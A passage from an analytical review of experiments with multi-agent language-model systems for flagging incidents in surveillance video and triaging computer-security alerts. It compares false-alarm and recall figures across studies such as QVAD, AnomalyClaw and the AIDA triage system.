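The 10% false-alarm rate is not evidence that discussion helped either, because systems without discussion can achieve similar rates. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models that described real clips of fights and ordinary activity, with a separate text classifier labelling each description. False-positive rates ranged from 8.5% with VideoLLaMA-3-7B to 24.5% with Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. The accuracy figures imply that the VideoLLaMA system caught about 75% of the fights and the Qwen system about 89%, so they differed mainly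 in how readily they reported a fight. Recognising a fight is a different task from recognising an abduction, and the comparison cannot show how the prototype would have performed without discussion.

The prototype shows that a describer, an assessor and a judge can exchange questions and send an alert within about ten seconds, using a webcam and a very small computer. Judging by its errors, later tests should include cases such as calm victims and assertive relatives. One clear example of a withdrawn false alarm would have shown that the discussion can work as intended, though not how often it does.

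The team could have measured the discussion's effect with little extra work by replaying the same 30 videos without it. It could also have counted withdrawn alerts in the agents' exchanges, which its software already logged. It would have needed to count real alerts as well as false ones, because a fair comparison requires equal recall.

Even then, 20 harmless scenes could have revealed only a large effect. In a standard exact test on paired results, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if discussion removed at least six false alarms and added none. Since two false alarms remained with discussion, the camera would have had to flag at least eight of the 20 scenes without it.

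A third version of the camera, in which a single model sees all five images and makes the decision itself, would also have been worth testing. If the discussion only recovers details that the captions left out, that model might have noticed them without discussion.

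## Controlled experiments on images and video

The child-abduction team never tested its camera system without the discussion between agents. Other groups have compared results with and without discussion, or made a similar comparison, on surveillance footage, product photographs, medical scans and computer-generated rooms. Several of these groups mainly wanted to reduce missed crimes, which affects when their agents ask questions.

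### Questions that send the describer back to the frames

In *QVAD*, Bekit, Karim and colleagues (2026) built an exchange much like the one at the fence. Their software takes a window of 128 video frames and keeps eight, most of them picked for movement. The describer, a small vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-4B, writes a caption. The assessor, a text model called Qwen3-4B, reads the caption and estimates the probability that something abnormal is happening. If the estimate is below 0.7, the assessor writes a question, and the describer processes the same eight frames again to answer it. The exchange ends when the estimate passes 0.7 or after two questions.

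In one clip, the first caption mentioned a person sitting on the floor with two others standing over them, and the assessor judged the scene normal. It then asked whether the seated person was under restraint or threat. The describer answered that someone was physically restraining the person, which the frames had shown but the caption had omitted, and the assessor changed its verdict.

Bekit and colleagues tested the system with zero, one and two questions. For three of the four video collections, they report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would give 50%. For the fourth, XD-Violence, they report average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall.

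| Video collection | No questions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime (real surveillance footage) | 77.2% | 82.2% | 84.3% |
| UBNormal (computer-generated scenes) | 78.0% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| ComplexVAD (one real location) | 49.8% | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| XD-Violence (mostly films and web videos) | 68.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

A higher AUC means that, averaged over all thresholds, the system flags fewer normal frames at the same recall. It does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold an operator would choose. On XD-Violence the questions made almost no difference, and Bekit and colleagues suggest this is because fights and explosions are obvious from the first caption.

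The gains also look fragile. On ComplexVAD, one question brought no improvement and a second raised the system from chance to 68%, which Bekit and colleagues attribute to the need for several steps of deduction. They report repeat runs only on UCF-Crime and UBNormal, where results varied by less than a point. On UBNormal, moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8 cut the AUC to about 66%, some 12 points below the score with no questions. They suggest that the lower threshold causes too many questions and the higher one too few. Under their rule the reverse should happen, since the assessor asks only when its estimate falls below the threshold.

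The main difficulty for false alarms is the timing of the questions. An assessor with 80% confidence in an assault after one caption asks no questions, so the system never checks its most confident alerts. The stopping rule is also lopsided, because a suspicious answer can end the exchange but a reassuring one cannot. In a clip of a car theft, the describer first reported no deliberate attempt to manipulate the door. The assessor then asked whether the person was inserting an object into the vehicle, got a yes and correctly changed its verdict to anomalous. If the clip had shown a harmless driver holding an umbrella, the extra question would have given the describer another chance to answer yes by mistake.

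Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, aimed even more openly at missed crimes. They argue that vision-language models are biased towards normality and tend to describe a crime as something innocent. In their system, a Witness (Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters) describes the video and can consult it to answer questions. A Detective (Qwen2.5, also 7 billion) writes the questions, and a Supervisor chooses the topic. The Supervisor can have the Detective ask three follow-up questions and keep the most useful, reword a question, split the inquiry into branches or stop. The Witness then answers a fixed list of questions about crime, and the Supervisor gives the verdict.

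The master's thesis behind this system, *Video Surveillance Metadata Extraction with Multimodal LLM Agents through Iterative Dialogue Exploration* (Domingos, 2025), provides some support for the idea that questions recover what descriptions omit. In one example, the description of a street scene left out information about cars that a direct question recovered.

On UCF-Crime, the best version of the dialogue asked only about events. It raised F1 from 40.3% to 52.1% on the task of telling crimes from normal scenes. A version that covered all four topics (the setting, the people, their social relations and the events) scored 50.7%. But a general reasoning method without the special crime questions scored 51.7%, so those questions may have added little. At naming the type of crime, the single model scored 48.3%, compared with 42.7% for the best form of dialogue.

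The team gives no false-alarm figures, and F1 could rise this much even if false alarms increased greatly. Suppose a detector catches 27 of 100 crimes and raises 7 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.40. If it then flags more events, catching 54 crimes and raising 54 false alarms, its F1 rises to 0.52. A system built to overcome a bias towards normality could easily produce more false alarms in this way.

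Better pictures had a bigger effect than the dialogue. On a second collection with higher visual quality, the single model scored 78.9% without asking questions, and the dialogue versions scored between 86% and 89%. Some of the videos also differ between the two collections, so resolution is not the only difference. In his thesis, Domingos measured the effect of resolution separately and found that it changed accuracy at naming the crime by up to 12 points.

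### An advocate that argues against the verdict

An advocate must argue against a verdict, whereas a describer takes a second look to supply a missing detail. In *AnomalyClaw*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried an advocate in a system that spots anomalies such as scratched products, cracked concrete, tumours and objects on a road. A proposer compared an image with pictures of normal examples and gave a verdict with its evidence and confidence. The advocate was then told to refute this output using the same normal examples. If the advocate was at least 60% confident in its refutation, the system overturned the verdict.

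One experiment compared several designs on 220 images using GPT-5.5, a leading model earlier in 2026 that OpenAI has since surpassed. The figures are AUCs averaged across image types.

| Design | AUC |
|---|---|
| One call to the model | 78.5% |
| Self-review | 72.6% |
| Proposer and advocate, simple scoring | 71.3% |
| Proposer and advocate, scoring that depends on confidence | 74.4% |
| A third call to settle contested cases | 69.4% |
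| The tool-using design the team kept | 83.7% |

Every form of argument did worse than a single call. Jiang and colleagues report that the advocate raised plausible objections to confident, correct verdicts. It was instructed to refute whatever it received, and it had no evidence beyond what the proposer had. The third call, which acted somewhat like a judge, intervened on 66% of the images and made the results worse. The team did not repeat these tests on other models, and 220 images is a small sample, but the losses are large enough to take seriously.

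The retained design still tries to refute suspected defects, but it does so by comparing images. One model lists up to three suspicious features and tests them over at most five turns. It usually uses a tool that crops the same region from the test image and the normal examples and places the crops side by side. If a suspected scratch also appears on normal products, the model drops it. The final score is the average of the score from this process and the score from a separate single-call judgement. On a larger test of 1,418 images, AUC rose from 75.1% to 81.4% with GPT-5.5, from 68.8% to 76.7% with ByteDance's Seed2.0-lite and from 71.3% to 74.8% with Qwen3.5-VL-27B.

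Jiang and colleagues also measured false alarms at a fixed recall, a comparison many studies of debate omit. With Seed2.0-lite and the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies, the share of normal images wrongly flagged fell from 77.8% to 61.0%. It fell for 11 of the 12 kinds of image, including from 51.7% to 16.7% for objects on the road, but rose slightly for brain scans, from 71.7% to 75.0%.

Much of the improvement probably came from grading the suspicions more finely and averaging two scores, rather than from the refutation. Seed2.0-lite hardly ever withdrew a suspicion, because in 95% of its checks it concluded that the suspicious feature was absent from the normal examples. GPT-5.5, by comparison, found a match in 41% of its checks. An experiment with the Qwen model also suggests that finer grading helped. When the researchers reduced its refutation scores to two values, high and low,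 the gain over a single call shrank from 3.5 points to 2.3.

The process also uses about three calls per image, while the baseline uses one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with three repeated one-call judgements, which they expect would narrow the gap. The model also still wrongly flags 61% of normal images, far too many for a usable alarm.

### The same observations, passed on in different ways

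In all these systems, the exchange changes the number of calls, the instructions and the information each model receives at the same time. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, isolated the effect of how observations pass between models. They ran one set of detectors over 799 test clips from XD-Violence and stored the results as text. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, described every four seconds of video in up to 40 words. Other software listed people, weapons, fire and vehicles, tagged sounds such as gunshots and screams, transcribed speech and marked threats or cries of distress.

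The same reasoning model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, then decided whether each clip needed a security operator's attention. It received the observations in one of three ways:

- **Messages:** three agents, for video, sound and speech, each read their own share of the stored text and wrote a report of at most 120 words. The deciding agent read the reports and could put up to three follow-up questions to them.
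- **Search:** the deciding agent used tools to look up observations by time or by subject, such as "gun", in a store that also recorded links between them.
- **Flat text:** the deciding agent read every observation in order of time, in a single pass.

A fourth system skipped the observations altogether. One audio-visual model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, received the clip itself with its soundtrack.

| System | F1 | F1 with a larger reasoning model |
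|---|---|---|
| Messages with follow-up questions | 0.930 | 0.891 |
| Search with tools | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Flat text, one pass | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| One audio-visual model | 0.968 | not applicable |

The larger reasoning model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with its extended thinking turned off. With this model, the message version performed significantly worse, and flat text performed about the same as before. The message version also used more than twice as much text per clip as the single pass.

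Mokhtari and colleagues give no precision or false-alarm count for the message version. Because the test contained 499 violent clips and 300 normal ones, the F1 scores limit the total number of mistakes, but they don't show how many were false alarms. With Gemma, messages must have produced roughly 65 to 75 mistakes and flat text 32 to 34. With the larger model, messages must have produced about 98 to 122.

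The follow-up questions had little chance of helping, because the agents who answered them could not go back to the video. A question could only recover details that the 120-word report had left out of the stored text, and the flat text already included all of those details. The comparison therefore tests summaries and questions together. A version with the reports but no questions would have separated the two, and the questions may have recovered some of what the summaries lost. The result does show that, for these models and clips, an exchange over stored text does not make up for what is lost by splitting that text among agents.

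Adding evidence that the pictures did not contain did help, though the gains were modest. On clips with sound, giving the flat-text system the sound tags raised F1 by 0.012, and sound and speech together raised it by 0.017. The two people who annotated a sample of the clips had relied on sound or speech for most of the violent ones.

### Where the false alarms came from

For some of the other versions, Mokhtari and colleagues published precision and recall on a separate development set of 151 clips. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

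| Version | Violent clips flagged, of 92 | Normal clips flagged, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat text | 88 | 6 |
| Flat text plus an automatic timeline and summary of events | 88 | 10 |
| Search with tools, first version | 79 | 6 |
| Search with tools, best version | 83 | 8 |

The first two rows happen to have the same recall. The timeline and summary contained only information already in the flat text, and the model raised four more false alarms with them. That difference is too small to prove much, but a designer would hope for fewer false alarms. The first search version raised as many false alarms as flat text and missed nine more violent clips.

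On the test set, the researchers read 40 clips that the first search version got wrong and flat text got right. Thirteen were false alarms, and in eight of those the agent had searched for something like a weapon and received the object detector's hits without the surrounding descriptions. The detector often mistook phones, cameras and tools for guns. A reader of the flat text would see "pistol" next to a description of a man making a call, but an agent that asked only about pistols would see just the detector's label. Specific questions can therefore cause false alarms as well as prevent them, if the answers leave out the context.

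The misses had other causes. In ten of the 40 clips, the agent stopped before it reached the incident. In nine, it read the decisive evidence and still answered wrongly, including a hockey fight in which a player struck another with a stick. The label was debatable in another nine.

Even the best of these systems would perform much worse on a real camera. Flat text caught 96% of the violent clips but also flagged six of the 59 normal ones, about 10%. If only one clip in 1,000 showed a threat, its precision would be about 0.9%. The high F1 scores depend on a test set in which 62% of the clips are violent, and a system that flagged every clip in that set would score 0.77.

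The clips are also easier than most surveillance footage because they come largely from films, web videos and news, where the camera tends to point at the action. When annotators were asked whether an operator would need to look at the clips, their answers almost always matched the violence labels. This suggests that the labels are fair, but also that the set contained few of the ambiguous clips that debate is supposed to help with.

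### A describer that denied what it had just described

Mokhtari and colleagues first told the describer to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. When they checked the stored text by hand, they found that the model was adding denials that would mislead any assessor. It ended 91% of its descriptions with a denial, typically that none of these things were visible, and sometimes did so straight after describing a gun.

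The software that linked observations recorded a contradiction whenever the model described something as absent that another detector had reported at the same moment. It recorded 11,188 contradictions with the faulty instructions. The researchers then asked for a factual description and told the model not to list things that were absent. The share of descriptions containing denials fell to 6%, and the number of contradictions fell to 16. All the results above use the corrected instructions.

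Rewording one sentence of the instructions fixed more than any debate over the descriptions could have. In a two-agent alert system, the original fault would have looked like useful disagreement. The assessor could have used thousands of exchanges to ask about weapons that the describer routinely reported as absent, and might have dismissed real weapons because of those reports.

Mokhtari and colleagues go a bit too far in concluding that real contradictions between agents are rare in this kind of footage, which would leave the agents little to debate. The software used a list of words to look for explicit denials, and the new instructions told the describer not to write any. If a detector reports a pistol and the description mentions a man on the phone, the two disagree in substance, but the software counts no contradiction. The eight false alarms that followed from stray detections show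 that such cases exist. The figure of 16 shows that agents seldom contradict each other explicitly, so an assessor that waits for an explicit contradiction before asking a question will hardly ever ask one.

The speech tagger first used a definition of a threat that included giving orders, and it marked 715 lines as threats, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129. As with the earlier correction, a clearer instruction removed the false warnings without a second agent having to dispute them.

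### One agent for each camera

Extra cameras can help settle doubtful cases, since a shape that looks like a man from one side may clearly be a fox from another. But Chang and colleagues, whose work on thresholds came up earlier, found that extra cameras can also cause false alarms, depending on how agents share their views. They generated 260 rooms with known contents and asked questions such as whether the room contained a vase. Each agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B and saw the picture from one camera.

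A single agent was fairly reliable. It answered yes for 91.7% of the objects its camera could see and for 7.0% of the objects that were not in the room. But when the team answered yes if any agent did, its accuracy on absent objects fell from 79.9% with four cameras to 46.6% with 32. One agent could make the whole team wrong, for example by mistaking a potted plant for a vase from one angle.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the agents' views. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy when an object is present and accuracy when it is absent.

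| Method | 4 cameras | 16 cameras | 32 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any yes | 89.1% | 80.2% | 73.3% |
| Two-round debate | 88.0% | 83.3% | not tested |
| Second look at the views that said yes | 89.9% | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| Text-only model reads the agents' reports | 89.7% | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| Require a minimum number of yeses, fitted to team size | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.9% |
| Share probabilities, with a fitted threshold | 94.6% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
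| One model sees every view | 93.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% |

Debate reduced false alarms at 16 cameras compared with accepting any yes, although, as Chang and colleagues stress, a debating team still got worse as it grew. Debate's balanced accuracy of 83.3% there means it correctly rejected at least 66.6% of absent objects, compared with 60.6% for the team without debate. With four cameras, debate lowered balanced accuracy by a point. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, debate lowered balanced accuracy by six points at four cameras and made almost no difference at 16. Requiring a minimum number of yeses, without any debate, beat debate by about eight points at 16 cameras with the larger model.

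Two of the other methods are more like the describer and assessor. In one, each agent wrote a short report on the objects it saw, and a text-only model read all the reports and chose the final answer. That answer matched the any-yes rule's on 92% to 97% of questions. An assessor that cannot see the room apparently has little basis for rejecting a report that mentions a vase, so it accepts the report.

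In the other, the model took a second look at the actual pictures, but only those that had produced a yes. With 32 cameras, this removed about a fifth of the false alarms while missing very few real objects. That is a surprisingly small improvement for a method that goes back to the evidence. When given all 32 pictures at once, the same model was right about 95% of absent objects. One likely reason is that the second look included only the misleading views, and left out the pictures in which the supposed vase was obviously a plant. If so, a check on a suspicious camera image should also include the views and moments that did not look suspicious.

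### Forecasting false alarms from four cameras

If every camera made mistakes independently, with the same probability f of a false yes, a team of N would avoid a false alarm with probability (1 − f)^N. That is too pessimistic, because some objects fool the model in many views and others in none. Chang and colleagues allow for this with a beta-binomial model. It gives each question its own false-yes rate, drawn from a bell-shaped or skewed curve called a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Once a question has its rate, the cameras err independently. The chance that none of N cameras gives a false yes is then

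β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next camera also returns a no. The factors grow towards 1 because each no makes it more likely that the question is easy. With α = 0.5 and β = 6.5, the average false-yes rate is about 7%. The chance of avoiding a false alarm is then 78% with four cameras and 40% with 32. For independent cameras with the same average rate, the chances would be 74% and 9%.

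The researchers estimated α and β from four cameras in one set of rooms, then used them to forecast the accuracy of larger teams in other rooms. For 32 cameras, the forecast accuracy on absent objects was 44.1%, and the actual accuracy was 46.6%. Across 15 combinations of model, team size and type of scene, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 11.0 when errors were assumed to be independent. A site owner could use the same method to estimate from a small trial how many false alarms a larger network would raise. The forecast also confirms that, under an any-yes rule, correlated errors delay the growth of false alarms but do not stop it.

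### Sharing probabilities

The most successful method replaces each agent's yes or no with its probability of yes, p, which the software reads from the model's first output word. The team adds up −ln(1 − p) over all cameras and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. A yes at p = 0.51 adds 0.7, while one at p = 0.9999 adds 9.2, so one camera with a clear view can outweigh many uncertain ones.

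In one room with four cameras, a single agent saw an apple and was almost certain of it. The total for the apple was 22.5, far above the threshold of 4.6, and the team correctly answered yes. There was no mug in that room, but one agent gave a mug a probability of 0.73. The total for the mug was 1.3, so the team correctly answered no, whereas the any-yes rule would have produced a false alarm.

The threshold on the total, like the cut-offs for single agents, rises with the size of the team, from about 4 with four cameras to 44 with 32. Chang and colleagues fitted it on rooms with known contents, and found that using 20 rooms worked nearly as well as using 208. With 32 cameras, the team correctly judged 98.9% of absent objects to be absent, so the false-alarm rate fell from 53.4% to 1.1%.

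Recall fell as well. With 32 cameras, the any-yes team found nearly every object in view, while the team that shared probabilities found about 94%. The losses were heaviest for objects that only one camera could see. With 16 cameras, the team that shared probabilities found 72.5% of the 69 such cases, compared with 85.5% for one model that saw every view. A variant in which each agent answers yes only above a very strict cut-off found 87.0%. On a perimeter, an intruder may usually be visible to only one camera, so that variant would often be the safer choice.

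The room tests also favor the method because many cameras look at the same objects. Chang and colleagues also tested it on real street scenes, asking about things like buses and traffic cones. The images came from cars with seven cameras that mostly point in different directions. With so little overlap, sharing probabilities mostly made the team less willing to report an object. False alarms fell from 26.3% to 17.4%, but recall for objects that only one camera saw also fell, from 83.1% to 75.6%. The method's lead in balanced accuracy, 82.0% against 80.8%, was too small to be reliable.

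## Controlled experiments on computer-security alerts

Computer networks are a good place to test whether a challenge brings in new evidence, because an agent that doubts a security alert can search for other records of the same user, computer or address. When an agent doubts a description of camera footage, it can usually only go back to the same frames.

Many large companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for attacks. Its detection software can raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. The team starts with alert triage, in which an analyst opens an alert, looks up what else happened around the same time, and either dismisses the alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. A wrong escalation wastes a colleague's time, but a wrong dismissal is usually worse because nobody may look at that alert again.

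A model that is good at removing false alarms can also dismiss many alerts about real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which a single language model closed about 90% of false alarms. It also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack, and 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue.

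### A test with live log searches

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on alert triage. Its test, ALERT-BENCH, was built by replaying four days of recorded network logs, with known attacks in them, through Wazuh, a program that security teams use to search logs and raise alerts. The system under test receives only one alert and must decide what to search for, such as other alerts on the same computer or other activity by the same user, and when to stop searching.

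The test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to attacks. Nearly all of the attack alerts come from two kinds of scanning. An attacker guessing web addresses to find hidden pages triggered 126, and a search for weaknesses in a WordPress site triggered 94. The harmless alerts are mostly successful mail logins and routine network traffic.

Tsegai and colleagues first tried five ways of using a single model. All five ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since surpassed several times.

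- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- **ReAct** makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- **Chain-of-Verification** investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before it revises.

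They then built AIDA, in which separate agents investigate, challenge and decide. The counts below follow from the published rates and totals.

| Method | Attacks caught, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 109 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 67 | 69 | 0.371 |
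| AIDA | 218 | 12 | 0.958 |

The simplest of the five methods did best, but it still missed 91 attacks (40.4%). Voting mostly made the system less likely to report an attack. A majority vote of three ReAct investigations raised 12 fewer false alarms than a single investigation and caught six fewer attacks.

The five methods often missed different attacks, and only 26 of the 225 escaped all five. A team that escalated every alert flagged by at least one method would have caught the other 199, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

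### Dismissal after an empty search

Of the 602 misses across the five methods, 211 came from investigations that never retrieved a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Across all five methods, agents that found no records dismissed 937 alerts correctly and 211 wrongly, so 18.4% of these dismissals missed an attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts in the test. An alert dismissed after empty searches was therefore about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, although the agents treated the empty results as reassuring.

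More searching did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but 11.9% after two empty results. The five methods made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them retrieved fewer records before dismissing one.

### Self-review made the decisions worse

Self-Refine changed 95 decisions when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 errors and making 79 correct decisions wrong. False alarms rose from 8 to 65, and attacks caught fell from 116 to 110. In 74 of the 95 changes, the review had retrieved no new record, so the model was only reinterpreting information it already had.

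Chain-of-Verification did more damage, correcting 25 wrong decisions but changing 132 correct ones to wrong. The model caught 121 attacks with about 16 false alarms before the review, and 67 with about 69 afterwards. Misses and false alarms both rose, so the review made the model worse at telling attacks from harmless activity, not just stricter about what counted as an attack.

### How AIDA divides the work

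AIDA has four roles and a shared record, called the ledger, to which agents can add entries but from which they can delete nothing.

The Strategist reads the alert and decides what evidence it needs. It can request up to five searches in a round. It must then commit to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1 and references to the supporting ledger entries. If it uses up its searches first, its next turn must be a thesis based on what it has found.

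The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software with no language model, and it doesn't interpret the results. It trims them to the relevant fields and writes them to the ledger, marking whether each search found records, ran correctly and found none, or failed. AIDA therefore has a program that copies log records in place of the describer, which removes the risk that a model will describe them wrongly. Important records can still be missing if the Strategist never requests them.

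The Adversary receives the alert, the thesis, the stated confidence and the evidence. Tsegai and colleagues withhold the Strategist's private reasoning so that the Adversary does not start from the same framing. The Adversary first checks that the facts in the thesis appear in the ledger. It can then object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that a specific piece of evidence is missing, and it rates the strength of its objection. It cannot search for anything itself. Its instructions are to accept a well-supported thesis and not to disagree by default, unlike the advocate in *AnomalyClaw*, which had to attack every verdict it received.

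The Judge reads the thesis, the challenge and the evidence. It then either gives a verdict or orders another round and tells the Strategist what to look for. A debate can last at most three rounds.

The Judge applies different standards to escalating and dismissing an alert. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it must either establish a harmless explanation or have an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case, and a search that finds nothing does not meet either condition. The Strategist's instructions also describe dismissal as the decision with more at stake. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation.

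### The mail login that looked like an attack

One alert reported that an employee had logged in to a mail server from an address inside the company. The detection software gave it a severity of 3 out of 15.

The Strategist found seven successful logins to the account from that address within three minutes. It argued that a person would not log in so often and that the pattern matched a script. It added that the alert belonged to a recognised category of attack, the use of valid accounts, and that it had found nothing that established a harmless explanation. It proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95.

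The Adversary objected with a strength of 0.85. The ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The attack category was not evidence of an attack, because the software attaches it to every successful login. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert in the first round. It found no concrete evidence of an attack and considered the login history complete enough to close the case.

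No agent searched for anything new after the challenge. All seven logins were already in the ledger, and the Strategist had concluded more from them than they supported. Its confidence was high, so a simple confidence cut-off would probably not have caught the mistake.

### Fewer misses and fewer false alarms had different causes

The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 proposals, and all 31 were escalations of harmless alerts. Review therefore cut false escalations from 43 to 12, a 72% reduction, on the same alerts and with the same evidence. Recall stayed at 96.9% because the Judge changed no verdict on an attack.

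The Adversary's review did not reduce misses, however. The Strategist's proposals already included all 218 attacks that AIDA caught. AIDA missed 84 fewer attacks than Direct-Prompt because its Strategist investigated and weighed evidence differently. False-alarm counts alone make Direct-Prompt look better, since it raised 11 fewer than AIDA, but it avoided false alarms largely by dismissing two in every five attacks.

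Which system is better depends on how common attacks are. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test. If they made up one alert in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of AIDA's escalations would be real attacks, compared with about 38% of Direct-Prompt's. The 38% figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

The 31 corrections also bear on whether a challenge needs new evidence. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round, so every correction came from rereading evidence already in the ledger. Self-Refine also mostly reread its evidence, with the opposite result. Tsegai and colleagues attribute the difference to AIDA's reviewer working in a separate context, without the investigator's reasoning. That is plausible, but they did not test the same reviewer with and without that reasoning. The reviewers' instructions also differed, as did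 the errors available to correct. AIDA's Strategist had proposed 43 false escalations and seven wrong dismissals, whereas Self-Refine began its review with eight false alarms and 109 misses. Separate agents can also give in to each other, so a separate context does not guarantee an independent opinion.

The Adversary's ratings also cast doubt on what the Judge contributed. The Adversary rated the strength of its objection at 0.8 or higher in all 31 cases that the Judge overturned, and at 0.2 or lower in the 1,216 that the Judge upheld. A one-line program that followed every strong objection would have given the same verdicts. The ratings also mean that the Adversary essentially agreed with the Strategist in all 19 cases that AIDA got wrong.

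### What happened when roles were removed

Tsegai and colleagues ran reduced versions of AIDA on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks, to see what each role contributed. The counts are again calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Version | False alarms, of 246 | Missed attacks, of 54 | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 5 | 4 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, no Judge | 9 | 3 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
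| Strategist and Judge, no Adversary | 4 | 2 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 1 | 4 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by their number.

Removing the Judge raised the number of false alarms from one to nine, and the resulting drop in F1 was statistically significant. The Adversary made the final decision in this version, so the result mainly shows that the agent that raises objections should not also rule on them. This version also produced more false alarms than having no review at all.

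Removing the Adversary made no clear difference to F1. The full system raised three fewer false alarms than the version without an Adversary but missed two more attacks, which looks more like a change in strictness than better judgement. Full AIDA's advantage over the Strategist alone was also too small to be statistically clear on 300 alerts, although false alarms fell from five to one with no change in recall. The 31 reversals in the larger test are stronger evidence that review helped, but the Judge was never run without the Adversary in that test. The gain may therefore have come from a second reading by a separate agent rather than from debate.

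The Strategist alone, with no opponent, scored 0.917 on this subset and used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full system. Direct-Prompt scored 0.744 on the full set and used nearly as many tokens as the Strategist, about 5,100 per alert. The two scores come from different numbers of alerts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of AIDA's advantage over the single-agent methods came from giving one investigator better instructions.

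### How far the result extends

In the main test, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.989, better than AIDA's. Nobody could have relied on such a filter in advance, since a broken link on an ordinary website can trigger the same kind of error. Still, a high score on this test required little more than recognising web scanning. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 scanning alerts from those two rules but only one of the other five attack alerts.

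The Strategist also had instructions suited to this material. It was told that, for scanning, the content of the alert may be the only sign of an attack, and that a lack of supporting records does not make the alert harmless. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the roles' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded network. This is a legitimate way to develop a system, but it favours AIDA over general-purpose methods.

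They therefore ran AIDA unchanged on a second recorded network, where attacks also included password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 belonged to attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. The Judge again reversed all seven false escalations of mail logins.

In the one attack it missed, an attacker was guessing web addresses in bulk, and the alert concerned one of the guesses. The Strategist searched the logs for that exact address, which appeared only once, so it found only the original alert. A search for the attacker's other requests would have revealed the other guesses. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same limited evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. Either could have asked for a broader search, but neither noticed that the first was too narrow.

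AIDA also depends heavily on the model. On the 300-alert subset, five models with openly available weights gave these results, with the published rates again converted into counts:

| Model | Attacks caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 54 | 31 | 0.777 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 30 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 43 | 0.098 |

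The small Qwen model matched GPT-4.1's score and beat models many times its size. Gemma caught every attack but raised 31 false alarms. Extra rounds helped some models and harmed others. GPT-OSS corrected seven wrong proposals and changed no right ones to wrong, while the smallest Llama corrected 18 but changed 33 right ones to wrong.

Newer models may need less help. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. The model identified 96% of the attacks and all of the false alarms. On a second set of 35 alerts, it caught four of five attacks and recognised every false alarm. These tests are easier than ALERT-BENCH because the model receives the captured network traffic behind each alert, so it doesn't have to work out where to look. Still, AIDA's advantage over a single GPT-4.1 agent may not carry over to the best models of late 2026.

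With GPT-4.1, AIDA cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds per alert. The cheapest single-agent method cost 1.6 cents per alert. For a team with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $1,090 a day and the single-agent method roughly $160.

### CORTEX and the 41.3% claim

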